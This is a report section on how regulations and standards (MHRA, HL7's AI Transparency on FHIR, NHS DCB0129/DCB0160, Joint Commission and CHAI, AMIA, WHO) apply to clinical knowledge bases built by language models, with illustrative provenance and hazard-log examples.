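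Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and derive from older EU law. They place much software in the lowest risk class, for which the manufacturer declares compliance without an outside assessment. Software that answers the same query could therefore need a notified body's assessment in France but not in England. The MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have faced stricter rules on monitoring their devices and reporting serious incidents.

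The MHRA does not regulate AI in medical devices under a separate law. In 2024 it started AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test ways to show that AI products are safe. In September 2025 it announced a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care, with recommendations due in 2026. Until new rules take effect, the existing regulations require the manufacturer to show that the whole product is safe and performs as intended. They set no specific standard for the triples, so the manufacturer has to justify its own error limits. NHS organisations apply separate clinical safety standards.

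## Standards and governance proposed by health informatics bodies

Device law may require a manufacturer to document how it built and checked a knowledge base, but it doesn't specify what to record about each triple. Health informatics bodies have proposed methods for related tasks, such as labelling data that AI has influenced and listing the ways software could harm patients. Builders have to adapt these methods because they were not written for knowledge bases filled by language models.

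### Labelling data that AI has influenced

HL7 is an international organisation that publishes standards for exchanging health data. One of them, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), divides health data into units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a prescription. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to show that AI produced or changed a resource.

The simplest method is for software to label the resource with the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code goes at the top of the resource, in the same place for every resource type, so other systems can find it. If AI supplied only part of the resource, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report, the software can also label that part. The label does not show which model was involved, how much it contributed, or whether a clinician checked the result.

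A separate provenance record can hold these details:

- what the AI produced or changed, and when
- the AI system, with its manufacturer and version
- the prompt, and any patient data or reference documents the system received
- a model card, in which the developer describes the model and its training data
- the people involved, such as a clinician who verified the output

HL7 accepts model cards in more than one format and prefers none. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that US certification rules no longer require such cards for AI in health record software.

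In an example from HL7, the record lists an AI system as the author of a care plan and a person as its verifier. The entry would be the same whether that person checked every detail or approved the plan after a glance.

The draft that HL7 released for its members to vote on in December 2025 let developers use the label, the provenance record or both. HL7 has since made the label compulsory and left the provenance record optional, so AI may have been involved even when there is no record. The revised draft also has a field for the AI's level of certainty.

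The guide was close to publication in late November 2026. HL7 had marked the working copy as the first version for trial use, but also as "not an authorized publication". Following the guide is voluntary unless a contract, regulation or another standard requires it.

At least one product already uses the draft. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a report of a developers' meeting, describes software by Malte Sussdorff for two German practices with about ten doctors. A language model turns dictated notes into suggested entries, a doctor approves them, and the software saves them with a provenance record. Sussdorff needed about a day to add the provenance records, so the method is practical. There are no figures on whether it helps doctors catch errors.

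HL7 relies on the software that produces a resource to declare the use of AI in a label, and does not try to detect AI itself. This could cause problems for a stored knowledge base. Suppose a hospital's software queries a knowledge base and saves a notice of untreated diabetes in a patient's record. If a language model wrote the triples behind the notice, the notice probably needs a label under HL7's broad definition of AI. But the software only ran the query, so it cannot apply the label correctly unless the knowledge base records where its triples came from.

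### A provenance record for one triple

HL7's guide covers health data in FHIR resources, but builders usually store triples in a graph or an ordinary database. The record below is an invented example that adapts HL7's scheme to a single triple and is not part of the guide.

| Field | Example | Nearest part of HL7's record |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney impairment, with both codes | The resource that AI produced |
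| Source passage | US metformin label, version 12, "Contraindications" | Data given to the AI |
| Model | Name, exact version and temperature | AI system |
| Prompt | Contraindications prompt, version 3 | Prompt |
| Date | 4 November 2026 | Time of use |
| Code matching | Matching software, terminology release and other candidates | A second provenance record |
| Reviewer | Name, date, decision and evidence consulted | Human verifier |
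| Expiry | 4 November 2027, or earlier if the label changes | None |

If the model produced the triple from its training alone, the source field should read "none". If a reviewer later finds a guideline that supports the triple, it should go in the reviewer's field. Listing it as the source would wrongly suggest that the guideline was in the model's input when the model produced the triple.

A triple may also pass through several AI systems, such as one model that extracts it, an embedding model that matches its terms to codes, and a third model that judges it. At the meeting that Health Samurai reported, Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out that each step in such a chain needs its own provenance record. HL7's guide does not yet explain how to link these records. Sussdorff's team saves the dictation text separately, with its own record, before the language model uses it. A builder who saved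 each extracted triple with its own record before matching could tell whether a wrong code came from the extraction or the matching.

A triple supported by several documents needs a separate record for each document, in case a journal later retracts one of them. The prompt and the model description can be stored once and linked to every triple the model produced with that prompt.

These records are most useful when a model or prompt turns out to be unreliable. They help people find the affected data, which is one of HL7's aims. Suppose a builder learns that version 3 of a prompt often confused "causes" with "treats", and that this version produced 4,000 of the 100,000 triples in a knowledge base. At 52 seconds per triple, the rate in Xu and colleagues' review of a heart failure graph, checking those 4,000 would take about 58 hours. Without a record of the prompts, reviewers would have to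 check all 100,000, which would take 25 times as long.

The records do not reveal the fault in the first place, and missing triples have no records at all.

### The NHS clinical safety standards

Two NHS standards in England cover the risks that health software poses to patients. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, general practices and other organisations that use the software. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the first versions to 2009 and the current ones to 2018.

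Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer, an experienced clinician who oversees the safety work. The manufacturer also has to produce three main documents:

- The risk management plan explains how the manufacturer will find and control risks.
- The hazard log lists the ways the software could contribute to harm, with the controls for each.
- The safety case report argues, with evidence, that the software is safe enough for its intended use.

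NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, adds that the log must track each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

Naming a clinical safety officer for a knowledge base makes one person responsible for overseeing its risks. Otherwise, the model's developer, the knowledge base's builder and the clinical reviewers could each assume that someone else had checked a triple.

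NHS sources differ on the standards' legal force. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, NHS England's guidance for developers, calls compliance "legally required". According to the national review, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty. In practice, a supplier that wants NHS customers has little choice but to comply, because NHS England advises organisations not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards.

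The legal duty is likely to become stricter. Since July 2025, new information standards can require health and care bodies to comply, and since February 2026 this duty can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises DCB0129 and DCB0160.

The review also found that the current standards do not adequately cover the risks of AI. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stricter requirements for riskier software, and considered the existing compliance checks too weak. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response explaining how it proposes to revise the standards.

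### A hazard-log entry for a false triple

In this example with invented numbers, a hospital uses a knowledge base to find patients with an untreated haemorrhage. Each year, 200 of its patients have a haemorrhage while taking warfarin.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The query omits bleeding patients who take warfarin |
| Cause | The false triple "warfarin, treats, haemorrhage" |
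| Effect | No notice appears, and the patient may continue to take warfarin |
| Severity | The patient could die |
| Existing control | Pharmacists review patients on anticoagulants and find 95% of these cases |
| Likelihood before new controls | About 10 patients a year whom neither the query nor the pharmacists find |
| New controls | A pharmacist approves every triple that links an anticoagulant to bleeding, and a tester runs the query on an artificial patient before each release |
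| Likelihood after new controls | A 2% chance that the triple remains in use, which would again affect about 10 patients a year |
| Remaining risk | Death is still possible but much less likely, and the clinical safety officer must judge whether this is acceptable |

The new controls make the harm less likely but no less severe. They reduce the average number of patients missed from 10 a year to 0.2. Because a stored error affects every matching patient, the risk is better described as a 2% chance of missing about 10 patients in a year than as one missed patient every five years.

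The NHS log template has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", but users interpret these terms in different ways, according to *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) by Safehand, a consultancy that runs courses on the standards. In this example, one manufacturer might enter an initial likelihood of 10 patients a year, while another that ignores the pharmacists' review might enter 200. The second log would appear to describe a much more dangerous product.

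The hospital also needs its own risk assessment under DCB0160. If it stopped the pharmacists' review, the number of patients missed because of the false triple would rise from 10 to 200 a year, even though the software had not changed. The manufacturer cannot control whether the review continues, so it should state in its safety case that the case relies on the review.

Once someone knows that a triple is false, the simplest control is to delete it. A hazard log is more useful for errors that nobody has found yet, so the logged hazard should cover any false "treats" triple that could cause a patient who needs treatment to be missed. The safety officer then needs evidence for the hazard's likelihood, such as how many planted errors the reviewers caught, because the 2% figure is otherwise a guess.

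NHS England says the standards help identify and reduce clinical risks, but it gives no figures. It does not compare errors or harm between organisations that follow the standards closely and those that do not.

### Guidance for hospitals and policymakers

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals in the United States. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an organisation of health systems, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 the two organisations published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (RUAIH), which advises hospitals on managing AI tools, including those for decision support.

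The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) represents more than 6,000 specialists in health information. It wrote to the US health department in February 2026 (*HHS Health Sector AI Request for Information*) and has set out its views on human oversight in its *Proposed Policy Positions*.

| Topic | Joint Commission and CHAI | AMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Ask the vendor how it tested the tool and checked it for bias | Require stronger evidence for tools with higher risk |
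| Local testing | Test the tool on local data, or ask whether the vendor will use a representative sample | No specific proposal |
| Monitoring | Check tools more often if they influence clinical decisions | Monitor high-risk tools continuously |
| Updates | Use current data, and arrange for the vendor to report changes | Decide who manages updates and is responsible for them |
| Incident reports | Record incidents internally and share them anonymously with an independent body | No specific proposal |
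| Legal force | Voluntary | None, as these are proposals to policymakers |

The request for current data is the part of this guidance that comes closest to addressing the content of a knowledge base. A hospital could, for example, ask the vendor which guideline editions the triples came from and how many triples are past their expiry date. The Joint Commission and CHAI also suggest comparing a tool's output with known results. For a knowledge base, this could mean running queries on artificial patients.

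Incident reports, like users' reports of faulty alerts, will mostly reveal visible errors. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, points out that they can rarely see the AI tools a hospital uses. A knowledge base is even harder to see, because its alerts look the same whether a person or a model wrote the triples.

CHAI (2026) released more detailed playbooks in May 2026, including one on managing outside suppliers, which would be relevant to a hospital that buys a knowledge base. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification programme a few days later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the programme does not certify individual AI products. A hospital's certificate therefore does not show that the triples in its software are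 correct.

AMIA wants humans to oversee a tool's design, its use with patients, the decision to deploy it, and its later monitoring and updates. It argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough. For a knowledge base, people would have to approve each release and take responsibility for later corrections, in addition to reading the notices. AMIA also wants people to review a tool's explanations and documentation, "not exclusively a secondary AI". A builder who relied only on other language models to check the triples and their sources would probably not meet that standard.

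AMIA is less convincing when it treats decision support as lower risk because a clinician stands between the software and the patient. That safeguard does not work for errors that give the clinician no sign of a problem, such as the missing notice about a bleeding patient.

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with images and other data as well as text, contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health care providers. The WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for use in health care, and require independent audits once a model is used on a large scale. It also recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks and make them accurate enough for those tasks. The recommendations are binding only in countries that adopt them into law.

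The audits would do little to catch errors in a stored knowledge base. If a builder collected false triples from last year's version of a model, an auditor who tests this year's version will not find them, and they stay in use after the developer has corrected the model.

### How well the proposals fit a knowledge base

HL7's records come closest to covering individual triples, but they document only where the data came from. The NHS standards apply to the finished software and treat false triples as possible causes of harm. The Joint Commission and CHAI focus on how hospitals choose and manage AI tools, while AMIA and the World Health Organization also address regulation.

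Healthcare IT News' *AMIA has suggestions to build trust in AI clinical decision support* reports that an earlier AMIA paper, on decision support that keeps learning while in use, called for information on the provenance of training datasets. Like the FDA's proposed files on foundation models, this information would not identify the source of a particular triple.

None of these proposals sets a minimum precision or coverage for a medical knowledge base. They also don't specify how many triples clinicians should review or how a builder should look for missing ones. A hospital that wants such requirements has to write them into its contract with the supplier. For example, the contract could oblige the supplier to include every contraindication on current drug labels and to correct a dangerous triple within 24 hours of a report.

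No published study appears to have tested whether provenance records, hazard logs or hospital certification reduce the number of wrong triples or the harm they cause. *Toward a responsible future*, from a group that AMIA co-sponsored in 2023, found no established methods for evaluating AI tools before and after deployment.

A researcher could easily test part of this by planting false triples in a knowledge base and randomly assigning clinicians to review it with or without the provenance records. If the records raised the share of planted errors caught from 60% to 75%, the study would need about 150 opportunities to catch an error in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if some clinicians were much better at finding errors than others.
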